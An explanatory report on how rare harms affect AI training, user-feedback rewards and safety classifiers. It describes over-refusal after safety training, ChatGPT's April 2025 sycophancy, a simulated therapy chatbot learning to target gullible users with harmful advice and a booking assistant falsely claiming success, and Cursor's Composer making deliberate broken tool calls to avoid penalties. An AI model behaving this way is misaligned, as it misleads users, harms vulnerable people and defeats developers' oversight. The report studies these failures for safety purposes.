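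These experiments do not show how the effect on reward models changes with the amount of harmful data. The researchers tested the Llama reward model after 10 of its 63 training steps, when it had seen 160 pairs, and it still preferred the sound response in at least 92% of test pairs. But this test captures an early point in one run, not the result of training fully on 160 pairs. They also did not mix harmful pairs with correct ones or use the corrupted reward models to train an assistant.

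### Adding safety data

A developer worried about rare harm can add examples that pair harmful prompts with safe responses. In *Equilibrate RLHF*, Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) mixed different amounts of such data with about 260,000 general examples and trained two models on the mixes, mostly with DPO. The mix with 20,000 safety examples was about 7% safety data, and the mix with 60,000 was about 19%. In the table, the safety scores are the share of responses that GPT-4 judged harmless, and the ability scores are averages over 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding.

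| Model and score | Original | 20,000 safety examples | 60,000 safety examples | 14,000 examples, new method |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3 8B, safety on WildChat prompts | 80.6% | 90.3% | 95.2% | 93.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, safety on hard search prompts | 53.8% | 70.9% | 77.6% | 90.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, ability | 67.3% | 67.3% | 59.8% | 67.9% |
| Qwen 2 7B, safety on WildChat prompts | 65.8% | 84.7% | 90.5% | 92.0% |
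| Qwen 2 7B, safety on hard search prompts | 54.5% | 69.9% | 76.6% | 90.8% |
| Qwen 2 7B, ability | 79.5% | 79.3% | 71.0% | 80.4% |

The first 20,000 safety examples improved safety a lot and barely lowered ability. The next 40,000 improved safety less and lowered ability by about eight points in both models.

Tan and colleagues attribute this drawback to over-refusal. In their example, a model that has learned to refuse without understanding the danger may refuse to discuss both acetaminophen (paracetamol), an ordinary painkiller, and acetomorphine, another name for heroin. This could happen even if every label were correct, unlike the earlier example, in which false flags on harmless answers about medicines caused the over-refusal.

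However, the table shows lower scores on tests such as school maths, where a model has little reason to refuse, and does not measure refusals directly. Some of the decline may be a loss of ability from training on so much data of one kind. Separating that loss from the effect of refusals would require counting refusals of harmless prompts.

The amount of safety data that helped depended on the type of harmful prompt. Scores stopped improving much after about 3,000 safety examples, or roughly 1% of the mix, on prompts that reveal malicious intent without naming anything dangerous. Other prompts name something dangerous without any bad intent, so the model has to know that it is dangerous, and scores on these kept rising up to 100,000 examples. Tan and colleagues conclude that safety training mainly teaches a model how to respond and adds little to what it knows. When they let the model look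 up information and check its own answer, its score on prompts that required knowledge of the danger rose from 73% to 90%.

The ibuprofen reply is a failure of knowledge in this sense. The user means no harm and the wording isn't suspicious, so training on a few thousand examples of malicious requests would probably not prevent it.

The method in the last column used 10,000 examples that required knowledge, 3,000 that involved intent and 1,000 that combined the two. It also changed the training to focus on the parts of each response that mattered most for safety. The comparison shows that 14,000 well-chosen examples can be enough, but because the training changed too, it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the choice of examples.

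### Why avoidance may need more examples than imitation

To avoid harm, a model has to learn to tell dangerous answers from similar harmless ones. That distinction is different for medicines, investments and computer commands, and 100 examples spread over many subjects are too few to define most of it. A model can imitate harmful examples without learning the distinction. If a pretrained model can already give many kinds of bad advice, training that makes one kind more likely can make the others more likely too.

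The training signal also differs. When a model is trained to reproduce a harmful response, every token in that response contributes to the gradient. A flag is a single label for the whole response, and it exists only if somebody noticed the harm. A small share of harmful examples could therefore be enough to teach imitation but not avoidance.

The results support only part of this explanation. For imitation, 10% harmful data was enough to teach a model to misbehave when fish came up, and average dishonesty in Lin and colleagues' experiments was about five points higher with 10% harmful data than with 1%. But 1% harmful data did not make any model more dishonest than it had been originally. None of these experiments tested 0.1%, which is closer to the rates in deployed assistants, so it is unclear whether so few harmful examples would affect behavior beyond the situations they cover.

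A small share of harmful examples was sometimes enough for a model to learn to avoid harm. The 3,000 examples of malicious intent in Tan and colleagues' experiments were about 1% of the data, but they were correctly labelled and had a good deal in common. The methods that Canavan and colleagues tested had no labels for the malicious data, and they did poorly when it made up 1% of the total. The number of labelled examples and the variety of harm they have to cover therefore seem to matter more than the percentage. This agrees with the earlier results on logistic regression with rare events.

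Researchers also judge the two kinds of learning by different standards. Puri and Prakash count imitation as successful when as few as 1.2% of a model's answers are misaligned. A detector with a ROC area of 0.75 has learned something about harm, but at a base rate of 0.1% nearly all its flags would be wrong. Because of these different standards, some of the asymmetry would appear even if models learned both equally well. A fairer test would use the same harmful responses at the same share, once as answers to reproduce and once as answers to avoid, and measure the change in the rate of harmful answers each time.

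The fish recipes suggest that the overall share of harmful examples may be the wrong measure. Poisonous recipes were 10% of the data but 100% of the fish recipes. A model trained to match the frequencies in its data will match them separately for each kind of prompt it can distinguish. Suppose 50 of 100,000 examples ask about taking ibuprofen with a blood thinner, and 40 of the answers wrongly say it is safe. Those answers are 0.04% of the data but 80% of the answers to that question.

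Over-refusal can arise in the same way. If most training examples that mention a drug end in a refusal, refusing becomes the usual answer to questions about drugs, even if those examples are a small part of the dataset. In either case, adding general conversations would lower the overall share of bad examples but barely change their share among answers to that kind of question. Adding correct answers to the same questions, and to similar harmless ones, would lower that share directly.

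## What happened when products were trained on user reactions

Several companies have trained deployed assistants on their users' reactions. Their reports cover far more people than the experiments above, but the companies had less control over what changed. The rare events in their data are mostly user reactions, and harmful responses often get none.

### Meta's reward for hearts

People who use the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a response to add a heart, and about 0.1% of responses get one. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used these hearts to train a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters.

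They chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them were more likely to return. Among new users, giving hearts at a rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8% higher odds of still using the chatbot in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. This is only a correlation, and people who enjoy chatbots may both give more hearts and come back.

The team built a dataset of a million responses, each with its preceding conversation, labelled 1 for a heart and 0 for none. They raised the share of hearts to 10%, which gave them 100,000 positive examples. They then trained a smaller Llama model to predict the label. It reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.85 on later conversations, and its average scores for ten earlier chat models had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in hearts those models had produced in live tests. Hearts were rare as a share of traffic, but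 Meta had enough of them to train a model that predicts which responses get them.

The enrichment made the scores too high to read as probabilities. Responses from the model trained without hearts scored 2.2% on average, about 22 times the real heart rate. The correction for resampling described earlier would lower such scores without changing their order, and Meta's training depended only on the order because it picked the best of four candidate responses.

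Han and colleagues trained three versions of the assistant with the same weights on a helpfulness reward (0.7) and a safety reward (0.3), but different weights on predicted hearts (0, 0.1 or 0.3). They then randomly assigned users to the versions, with at least a million prompts for each.

| Result | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hearts per million responses | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
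| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| False refusals on test prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The smaller gain in hearts is uncertain, with a 95% range of about 1% to 19%, but the larger gain is clear. The model with the larger gain scored 0.25 points below the original on helpfulness. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap means raters would prefer the original model's response about 56% of the time.

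Safety violations rose by about an eighth at both heart weights. The paper's summary says hearts increased "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which is more favorable than this result supports. But the paper gives no margin of error for the violations, and tripling the heart weight did not increase them further, so chance may explain part of the rise.

The most visible side effect was frequent goodbyes. Users often gave a heart as they ended a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The model trained with the highest weight on hearts began adding affectionate sign-offs such as "bye, sending love!" and repeatedly said goodbye to a user typing gibberish. Both models trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original model.

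The sign-offs probably explain little of the 28% gain. If a message with "bye" gets twice the usual number of hearts, adding "bye" to another 2% of messages would raise total hearts by only about 2%. The rest of the gain may have come from a more cheerful tone, which Han and colleagues found by reading responses and using a sentiment classifier. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

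### What a missing heart means

The dataset gives a 0 to every response without a heart, including dull answers, dangerous answers, and answers the user liked but did not react to.

Suppose 0.1% of responses are harmful, and users give hearts to harmful and harmless responses equally often. About 100 of the dataset's 100,000 responses with hearts are then harmful, as are about 900 of the 900,000 labelled zero. Both groups are 0.1% harmful, so the labels carry no information about harm. If users gave hearts to harmful responses twice as often as to harmless ones, the reward model would learn to favour harmful responses.

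Treating silence as a negative can still rank responses correctly if users give hearts to the same fraction of all the responses they like, as in Elkan and Noto's analysis of unlabelled data. Hearts don't meet that condition because people use them for warmth and farewells. The reward model was poor at telling factual responses from non-factual ones, so it would probably miss the ibuprofen reply, and a friendly "yes, that's fine" might well score higher than a careful warning.

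Refusals have the same problem. Suppose users give hearts to 0.1% of ordinary answers but only 0.02% of justified refusals. A perfectly accurate reward model would then score refusals at a fifth of the level of ordinary answers. Han and colleagues found that their model sometimes gave valid refusals low scores. They tried filtering out the data responsible with a safety classifier, but this helped only marginally, so they kept the data and relied on the separate safety reward. Filtering may have helped so little because removing unsafe responses that had hearts does not give refusals any more hearts. A better predictor of hearts would not help either, because the low scores reflect what users did.

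Learning from single responses instead of pairs was a much smaller problem. Han and colleagues took a public set of comparisons, kept one response from each pair, and labelled it 1 if the rater had preferred it and 0 if not. A reward model trained on these labels was only 3% less accurate at predicting preferences than one trained on the full pairs. But a 0 in that dataset meant that a rater had read the response and rejected it.

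### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that ChatGPT encouraged a user who jokingly proposed opening a cafe for soggy cereal. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring an earlier version the next day.

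A week after the release, OpenAI reported that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer training data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. The usual tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests used to decide whether to launch a model measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users.

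The explanation for the flattery is less certain. In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI wrote that it believed the combined changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. Retraining the model without the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would test this directly, but OpenAI did not publish the result of such a test or the weights of the rewards.

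The explanation is plausible, because changes that are safe separately can be unsafe together. Suppose the main reward is 0.25 points lower for a flattering response than for a frank one, and three changes each raise the flattering response's relative score by 0.1. The frank response still leads by 0.15 after any one change, but after all three the flattering response leads by 0.05, and training pushes the model towards it.

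Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams reviewing the update inside the company reached a firmer conclusion, that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. Four employees also said that people in the trial were more likely to come back to the new version daily.

However, the late-March version that OpenAI restored was also among those that its chief executive, Sam Altman, called too sycophantic. A reward added in April cannot explain that version's sycophancy. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), indicates that the company already used thumbs ratings in some form, and that earlier use may have contributed.

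Research on sycophancy also points to more than one cause. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that training harder on a reward makes a model more sycophantic if sycophantic responses are overrepresented among high-scoring responses. But *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) found that SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, already validated the user in 81% of its answers to open-ended questions after supervised fine-tuning, up from 19% at an earlier stage. Much of that model's validation came from the example responses it was fine-tuned on.

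The flattery was too common to count as a rare harm, and complaints exposed it within two days. Less common harms could go on for longer. At the time, OpenAI was not searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Their newspaper found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. Journalists found the cases one by one, so they don't show how common such crises are, and neither account ties them to the thumbs-based reward.

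OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and let behaviour problems block a launch even when user trials look good. But some users remained attached to GPT-4o. When the company decided to retire it in February 2026, 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still used it every day, and Fortune (2026) reported protests from people who found its replacement cold.

### When only 2% of users reward bad advice

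A reward can also favour a harm that most users would reject. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) showed this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. In each round, an assistant based on Llama 3 8B held conversations, and another language model rated them from 1 to 10 as the user would. The top sixteenth of conversations became thumbs-up examples and the bottom sixteenth thumbs-down examples. The researchers then used KTO to update the assistant on these examples before the next round.

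The experiments used four settings: a therapy chatbot, a booking assistant whose booking tool always failed, advice on whether to try something risky, and political questions. When every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, the assistant learned it in only a few rounds. The therapy chatbot encouraged drug use and theft, and the booking assistant claimed that failed bookings had gone through.

In a further test of the therapy chatbot, only some users were susceptible. These users gave high ratings to responses that supported a harmful wish, while the rest favoured responses that advised against it. The chatbot could read a note about each user's character, which described susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, it learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while giving the others appropriate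 advice. One user was a restaurant owner who had shouted at his staff and his wife. The chatbot helped him explore the causes of his anger when his note described him as open to feedback, but told him to yell more often when it described him as believing the chatbot was infallible.

The paper reports results for minorities as small as 2%. Its 2024 version adds that the effect showed little sign of fading at smaller shares, but the later version omits this from the corresponding passage.

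Selecting the extremes may have helped such a small group have an effect. If the top sixteenth was chosen from all the conversations together, susceptible users could supply up to 32% of the thumbs-up examples despite being 2% of users. This kind of enrichment can happen without anyone intending it. The note then let the chatbot learn a separate response for each group, much as the models trained on poisonous fish recipes misbehaved only when fish or the sea came up.

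### Why average ratings looked good

This can go unnoticed. For example, suppose susceptible users rate encouragement 9 and good advice 3, while everyone else rates encouragement 2 and good advice 8.

| What the chatbot does | Rating from the 2% | Rating from the 98% | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gives everyone good advice | 3 | 8 | 7.90 |
| Encourages everyone | 9 | 2 | 2.14 |
| Encourages only the susceptible 2% | 9 | 8 | 8.02 |

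Average user feedback is highest when every susceptible user gets harmful advice and everyone else gets good advice. A developer who compared this with giving everyone good advice would see a small improvement, despite the harmful advice.

A live trial that counts rare reactions would be even less likely to reveal the problem. In Meta's trial, about 1,000 of a million responses from the original model got a heart, and the margin of error on the difference between two versions was about 90 hearts. If a new version produced 1,000 more harmful responses and users gave them hearts at the usual rate, the total would change by about one heart.

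Standard tests missed the harm too. Williams, Carroll and colleagues ran two tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. Lower scores are better in the table.

| Therapy chatbot | Sycophantic answers | Sycophantic feedback | Toxic language |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| All users susceptible | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| 2% of users susceptible | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
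| Trained with safety data added | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

The chatbot trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as the original, presumably because the test prompts did not include notes about gullible users. Adding safety data gave the best scores but did not reduce harmful encouragement in therapy conversations.

Averages can also hide failures that are common in particular topics. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of guidance conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. A developer can find such clusters by sorting conversations by topic, but susceptible users are harder to find because the developer may not know which trait to sort by.

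Targeting raises ratings only if the chatbot can recognize susceptible users. With the ratings above, encouraging a user raises the expected rating only if that user is more likely than not to be susceptible. At a 2% base rate, the odds that a user is susceptible start at 1 to 49, so a clue has to be more than 49 times as common among susceptible users as among others. The notes about character provided a clue that strong.

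Williams, Carroll and colleagues also tested other clues to which users were susceptible, this time with half of them susceptible. When the clue was an arbitrary trait, the chatbot soon learned to encourage users whose notes said they liked red and not those who preferred blue. In the two hardest versions, it had no notes and had to rely on subtle differences in the opening message or on the user's later replies. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with others.

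That is a likelihood ratio of only 3.75. If 2% of users were susceptible, about 13 of every 14 people the chatbot encouraged would dislike the encouragement, and the average rating would fall. Training would therefore discourage such imprecise targeting. Small groups of susceptible users are most at risk when an assistant has detailed information about each user, for example from memory of earlier chats.

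### Filters that changed the form of the harm

Williams, Carroll and colleagues tried two kinds of protection, one of which was mixing in public safety data. This helped little, even when the safety data made up 75% of the training examples. The fish recipes suggest this is because examples without the clue about gullibility don't necessarily change what the chatbot does when the clue is present.

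They also had GPT-4o mini veto harmful conversations before training. They tested four versions of this, including one that used the vetoed conversations as thumbs-down examples. The veto often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best. In the therapy and political settings, it removed most of the harmful conversations, yet the assistant still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. In the booking setting, the assistant stopped lying about failed bookings and instead began talking users out of booking. GPT-4o mini often missed this, although its instructions stated that users could not see the errors.

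The coding company Cursor trains its model, Composer, on the reactions of users of its live product. At first it discarded examples in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. Composer then learned to make broken calls on hard tasks. As AI Beat's *the agent learns to dodge* (2026) explains, a discarded example brought no penalty. Suppose a success earns 1 point and a failure loses 1. On a task with a 20% chance of success, an attempt scores −0.6 on average, while a broken call loses no points. Training makes attempts less likely but doesn't discourage broken calls, so the share of broken calls grows.

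Filtering harmful responses out of reinforcement learning data could carry the same risk. The model learns nothing from a harmful response that was discarded, but a harmless refusal that users dislike still gets a low score and becomes less likely.

Several features of the simulations probably made the harmful behaviour easier to learn than in a real product. The booking tool always failed, and in the advice setting users who took the risky action always had a good experience. The simulated users were also much more consistent than people are, and they supplied far more feedback. An eighth of all conversations became training examples, whereas one response in 1,000 gets a heart at Meta. At Meta's rate, a million responses would include about 20 hearts from a 2% minority, although a very large service would still collect thousands over time. Williams, Carroll and colleagues did not test real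 users, partly for ethical reasons, so their results show that targeting can happen, but not how often it does.

### Rare harms that users do flag

When users overlook or enjoy a harm, a reward based on their reactions does not discourage it and sometimes encourages it. The simulations show this most directly. Meta's results fit the pattern but are weaker evidence. Anthropic's finding that users favoured potentially disempowering conversations also fits.

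These cases show much less about rare harms that users notice and report. Meta's reward model learned only from hearts, so a response with a thumbs-down counted the same as one with no reaction. OpenAI used thumbs-down ratings but has not reported what effect they had on their own. In the simulations, the 98% of users who gave harmful encouragement low ratings continued to get good advice. This suggests that complaints can protect the people who make them, but the complaints in the simulations were plentiful and accurate.

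Cursor's users probably come closest to reporting harm reliably, since programmers usually notice when code does not work. Cursor argues that gaming the reward is harder with real users than on a benchmark, and that each attempt in effect becomes a bug report. According to a summary on the developer news site daily.dev, training on reactions made Composer's edits 2.28% more likely to persist and cut dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. It also taught the model to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions. These failures are common and produce many examples, so they do not show whether a few correct flags could remove a rare failure.

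A direct test would be to train two versions of an assistant that differ only in whether the data include the flagged examples, then have experts grade random responses from each. If a harm occurs in 0.1% of responses and including the flagged examples halves that rate, the test would need about 47,000 graded responses per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at 95% confidence. For a harm as rare as GPT-5.4's unsafe help with self-harm, it would need about 1.3 million. Counting complaints would take less work, but complaints can also fall because the harm has become harder to notice, as happened when the booking assistant stopped lying and began talking people out of their plans.

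## How safety classifiers find rare harm and set thresholds

When users rarely report a harm, the developer has to search for examples of it. A safety classifier can narrow the search, but it needs some examples before it can recognize the harm. Someone then has to set the minimum score for flagging an example.

### Choosing what people label

OpenAI faced the shortage of examples when it built the moderation system it released in 2022. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how OpenAI trained a classifier to score text for eight kinds of unwanted content. Self-harm appeared in only 0.04% of the sampled user prompts, and hateful threats in 0.017%. People would have had to label about 2.5 million randomly chosen prompts to find 1,000 examples of self-harm.

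The team used active learning instead, in which the current version of a classifier helps choose what people label next. They scored a large random batch of live traffic and drew texts from it in three ways. They picked some at random, so that part of the data still resembled ordinary traffic. They chose others for scoring above a threshold in some category, which made them likely to be harmful. The rest had scores closest to 0.5, where the classifier was least certain.

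To test this, they first trained two classifiers on the same 6,000 public examples. In each of three rounds, they scored 500,000 live texts and added about 2,000 of them to each classifier's training set, choosing them by active learning for one classifier and at random for the other.

| Content | Share of random picks | Share of active-learning picks | Increase |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 17× |
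| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% | 21× |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 21× |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22× |
| Any unwanted content | 3.4% | about 40% | 12× |

Over three rounds, that comes to about five self-harm examples from random picks and 110 from active learning. The 22-fold increase is uncertain because 0.03% of 6,000 texts is only about two, but active learning found at least ten times as many examples in every category. The classifier trained on its picks also improved more in every category than the one trained on random picks.

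Only the random picks can reveal a kind of harm that the classifier scores near zero, as with the subscription fraud in the earlier example.

Labelled live traffic was hard to replace with public or synthetic data. The team measured how well classifiers detected self-harm in live traffic, using the area under the precision-recall curve. A perfect classifier scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores about the base rate. A classifier trained on 90,000 public examples scored 0.06. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples, which seem to have been aimed mainly at errors about hate speech, raised this to 0.09. Adding 60,000 labelled live texts raised it to 0.62. In another test, the team generated twice as much synthetic text as they had labelled data, and training on it without checking the labels made the classifier worse.

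### Shortcuts and audits

Enrichment can also teach a classifier to treat a phrase as harmful in itself. One public dataset had 21 examples containing the phrase "all immigrants", and 17 of them were hateful. A classifier trained on it tended to flag the phrase by itself. As with the poisonous fish recipes, the result depended on the harmful share among examples of that kind, which here was 81%.

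Markov and colleagues countered this with sentence templates such as "[subject] is selfish". They filled the blank with either a group of people or an object such as a black blanket, so that neither the insult nor the group's name was enough to make a sentence hateful. Adding these examples raised the area under the precision-recall curve for hateful content from 0.42 to 0.55, but the area for graphic violence fell from 0.17 to 0.09.

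If auditors recheck a random sample of labels, they will agree with the labellers nearly every time, because nearly every text is harmless. For each category, OpenAI's auditors instead checked 10 texts that labellers had marked as harmful and 10 that the classifier scored above 50%. The first group reveals harmless texts that the labellers flagged, and the second reveals harmful texts that they missed. The team combined both kinds of error in an F1 score. This procedure never samples harmful texts that both the labeller and the classifier missed, so it overestimates recall through the same verification bias as in cancer screening.

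The team also looked for wrong labels by training a model on each half of the data and having it score the other half. They audited a sample of the cases where a model's prediction contradicted the label. If more than 30% of the sample had wrong labels, people relabelled all the contradictory cases. This avoids the risk of deleting correct labels on unusual harms.

### Searching for the classifier's mistakes

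Active learning finds harm in ordinary traffic, while adversarial training adds examples that someone produced to make the classifier fail. At the nonprofit Redwood Research, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to screen a text generator's output and block passages in which somebody gets hurt. They gave contractors a tool for finding harmful passages that the classifier let through, then trained the classifier on those passages.

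Redwood Research found that it could set a very conservative threshold without making the surviving text much worse. That threshold cut the share of harmful passages from about 2.4% to about 0.003% on ordinary prompts. Yet contractors using a tool for finding failures could find one in the original classifier every 13 minutes. Adversarial training roughly doubled that time. Redwood later wrote that it had fallen short of its aim, which was a system that never produced a passage describing an injury, as far as anyone could tell. A failure rate measured on random traffic is therefore a poor guide to how a classifier performs when people are trying to defeat it.

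Developers have since automated much of the work of producing examples. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic trained classifiers to block information about chemical, biological and similar weapons. Anthropic wrote lists of forbidden and permitted content, and a language model then produced examples of both, as well as adversarial examples. The permitted list for chemical weapons includes explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications, because a classifier tends to flag a whole topic if it is trained without harmless examples close to the forbidden content. A model can write any number of examples this way, however rare the harm is, but they cover only the harms that somebody thought to list.

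### What a miss costs

Even a good classifier only produces scores, and the right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose a response has probability *p* of being harmful. Let C_FP be the cost of a false flag and C_FN the cost of a miss. A flag is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_FP. Letting the response through has an expected cost of *p* × C_FN. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

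*p* × C_FN > (1 − *p*) × C_FP

which rearranges to

*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false flag, the threshold is 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001), a standard reference for this method, Elkan argues that changing the balance of the training data has little effect on some common classifiers, and recommends training on the data as they are and weighting the two mistakes afterwards.

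The detector from the opening example shows how much the weight given to each kind of error matters. The table uses the three criteria from the section on medical screening, again with 100 harmful responses among 100,000. It shows the total weight of the errors, with one false flag counting as 1.

| Threshold | Misses | False flags | Cost if a miss costs 10 | Cost if a miss costs 99 | Cost if a miss costs 999 |
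|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Flag nothing | 100 | 0 | 1,000 | 9,900 | 99,900 |
| Stricter | 30 | 102 | 402 | 3,072 | 30,072 |
| Original | 10 | 999 | 1,099 | 1,989 | 10,989 |
| Looser | 5 | 2,480 | 2,530 | 2,975 | 7,475 |

Each of the three thresholds is the best choice under one of these assumptions about how bad a miss is. If a miss is only ten times as bad as a false flag, using the original detector is worse than having no detector.

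### Why the scores have to match live traffic

The 1% rule works only if a score of 1% means a 1% chance of harm in live traffic. In the earlier example, where 10% of the training data were harmful but the real base rate was 0.1%, the live odds of harm were 111 times lower than the odds given by the raw score. A raw-score threshold of 1% would therefore flag responses with as little as a 0.009% chance of harm, as if a miss were about 11,000 times as bad as a false flag. To flag responses at a real 1% chance of harm, the raw-score threshold would have to be 53%, or 91% for a classifier trained on data that were half harmful.

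Scores can be wrong even for the data they come from. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) asked six general-purpose language models to judge about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, from seven safety benchmarks, and all six models were overconfident. Temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same number, cut their calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. But Hu fitted that number on balanced data, so a developer would still have to correct the improved scores for the real base rate of harm.

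The base rate also affects which model is best. Hu compares models by a cost per item:

(1 − base rate) × false positive rate + base rate × relative cost of a miss × miss rate

When at most 5% of content is harmful, OLMo 2 7B has the lowest weighted error of the six models because it flags only 10% of harmless items, although it misses 54% of harmful ones. The comparison leaves out the option of flagging nothing. If 1% of items are harmful and misses and false flags count equally, OLMo's weighted error is 0.10 per item, compared with 0.01 for flagging nothing. At that base rate, OLMo is better than flagging nothing only if a miss is at least 21 times as bad as a false flag. These figures use each model's default decisions on deliberately difficult items, so a stricter threshold or easier traffic would change them.

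A developer can also choose a threshold without relying on probabilities, by measuring the total loss from errors at several thresholds on held-out data and picking the threshold with the lowest total. *Empirical Thresholding*, a set of university lecture slides, gives an example from credit scoring in which the threshold chosen this way was far from the one the formula gives. Such gaps can arise when the model has the wrong form or too little data. For rare harms, this method has too few examples to work with. With 100 harmful responses in the held-out set, a measured recall of 90% has a margin of error of about six percentage points, or six missed responses. If a miss counts 99 times as much as a false flag, those six misses count as much as nearly 600 false flags.

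Developers often don't know exactly how much harm each kind of error does, and base rates change. Flores, Schiff and colleagues therefore argue in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) that classifiers should be judged over a range of thresholds and base rates. They reviewed papers from three machine learning conferences and found that most used either one fixed threshold or only the top-ranked cases. They prefer measures that evaluate the predicted probabilities themselves, such as cross-entropy.

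Judging a classifier only by its top-ranked cases makes sense for a fraud team that can check 100 cards a day, but not when users will each set their own threshold. A developer who uses cross-entropy for rare harms would have to compare the classifier's score with that of one that always predicts the base rate.

### Flag rates in deployed systems

A popular product can only use a safety classifier that flags few requests. Sharma, Tong and colleagues report that the version of Anthropic's weapons classifiers they considered practical to deploy would have raised the refusal rate on Claude.ai by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. An earlier prototype refused far more requests. On an automated test, the deployable version raised the share of harmful attempts refused from 14% to over 95%.

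*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a flag rate of 0.05% for a newer system run on a month of live traffic from December 2025. The paper contrasts this with the earlier 0.38%, but the new design may explain only a little of the drop, because a version of the older system refused just 0.073% of live traffic in the researchers' own measurements.

A flag rate of 0.05% is 50 flags per 100,000 queries. If one of the 100,000 queries really sought help with a weapon that could kill thousands of people, and the classifier caught it, the other 49 flags would be wrong. Blocking all 50 would still be worthwhile if missing the real one were more than 49 times as bad as wrongly refusing a query, which seems easily true for such a weapon. Wrongly refusing 49 queries to stop one mildly rude reply would be much harder to justify.

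### Cheap checks before expensive ones

Both the newer Anthropic system and Google DeepMind's use a cascade, in which a classifier that needs little compute checks everything and passes only suspicious cases to a more accurate one that needs more. The first stage can raise many false alarms because they only trigger a second check, but it has to catch nearly all the harm because anything it misses never reaches the second stage.

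Suppose the low-compute first stage flags 98% of harmful responses and 5% of harmless ones, and the high-compute second stage then flags 92% of the harmful responses and 1% of the harmless responses it receives.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Harmful share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All responses | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% |
| Passed on by the cheap stage | 98 | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| Flagged by the expensive stage | 90 | 50 | 64% |

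The cascade has the same recall as the opening detector, but its precision is 64% instead of 8%. The first stage, which uses less compute, raises the base rate of harm among the responses that reach the second stage, so this is enrichment within the detector. Real cascades may do worse if the second stage tends to wrongly flag the same harmless responses as the first.

In Anthropic's system, the first stage is a probe, a small classifier that reads the assistant's internal activations as it writes. The assistant has already computed these activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a second stage, which combined the probe's score with that of a separate language model. The second stage cleared more than 99% of the traffic it received, so the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic. The system needed about 40 times less computation than running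 one large classifier on everything.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built a similar system for prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. Their probe decides cases when its score is very low or very high, and a Gemini model decides the rest. Passing 8% of cases to Gemini gave a lower error than using either the probe or Gemini alone. With fewer cases passed on, the combined system still beat Gemini 2.5 Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error were wide.

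The probe's threshold minimizes a weighted sum of error rates on held-out data, with the false positive rate on ordinary prompts counted ten times as heavily as the miss rate. Because ordinary prompts are far more common than attacks, a single missed attack can still count for more than a single false flag. If one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, each missed attack would count about 100 times as much as each false flag. If one in 10,000 were an attack, it would count about 1,000 times as much.

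| Classifier | Ordinary coding prompts flagged | Harmless security questions flagged | Attack prompts missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% |
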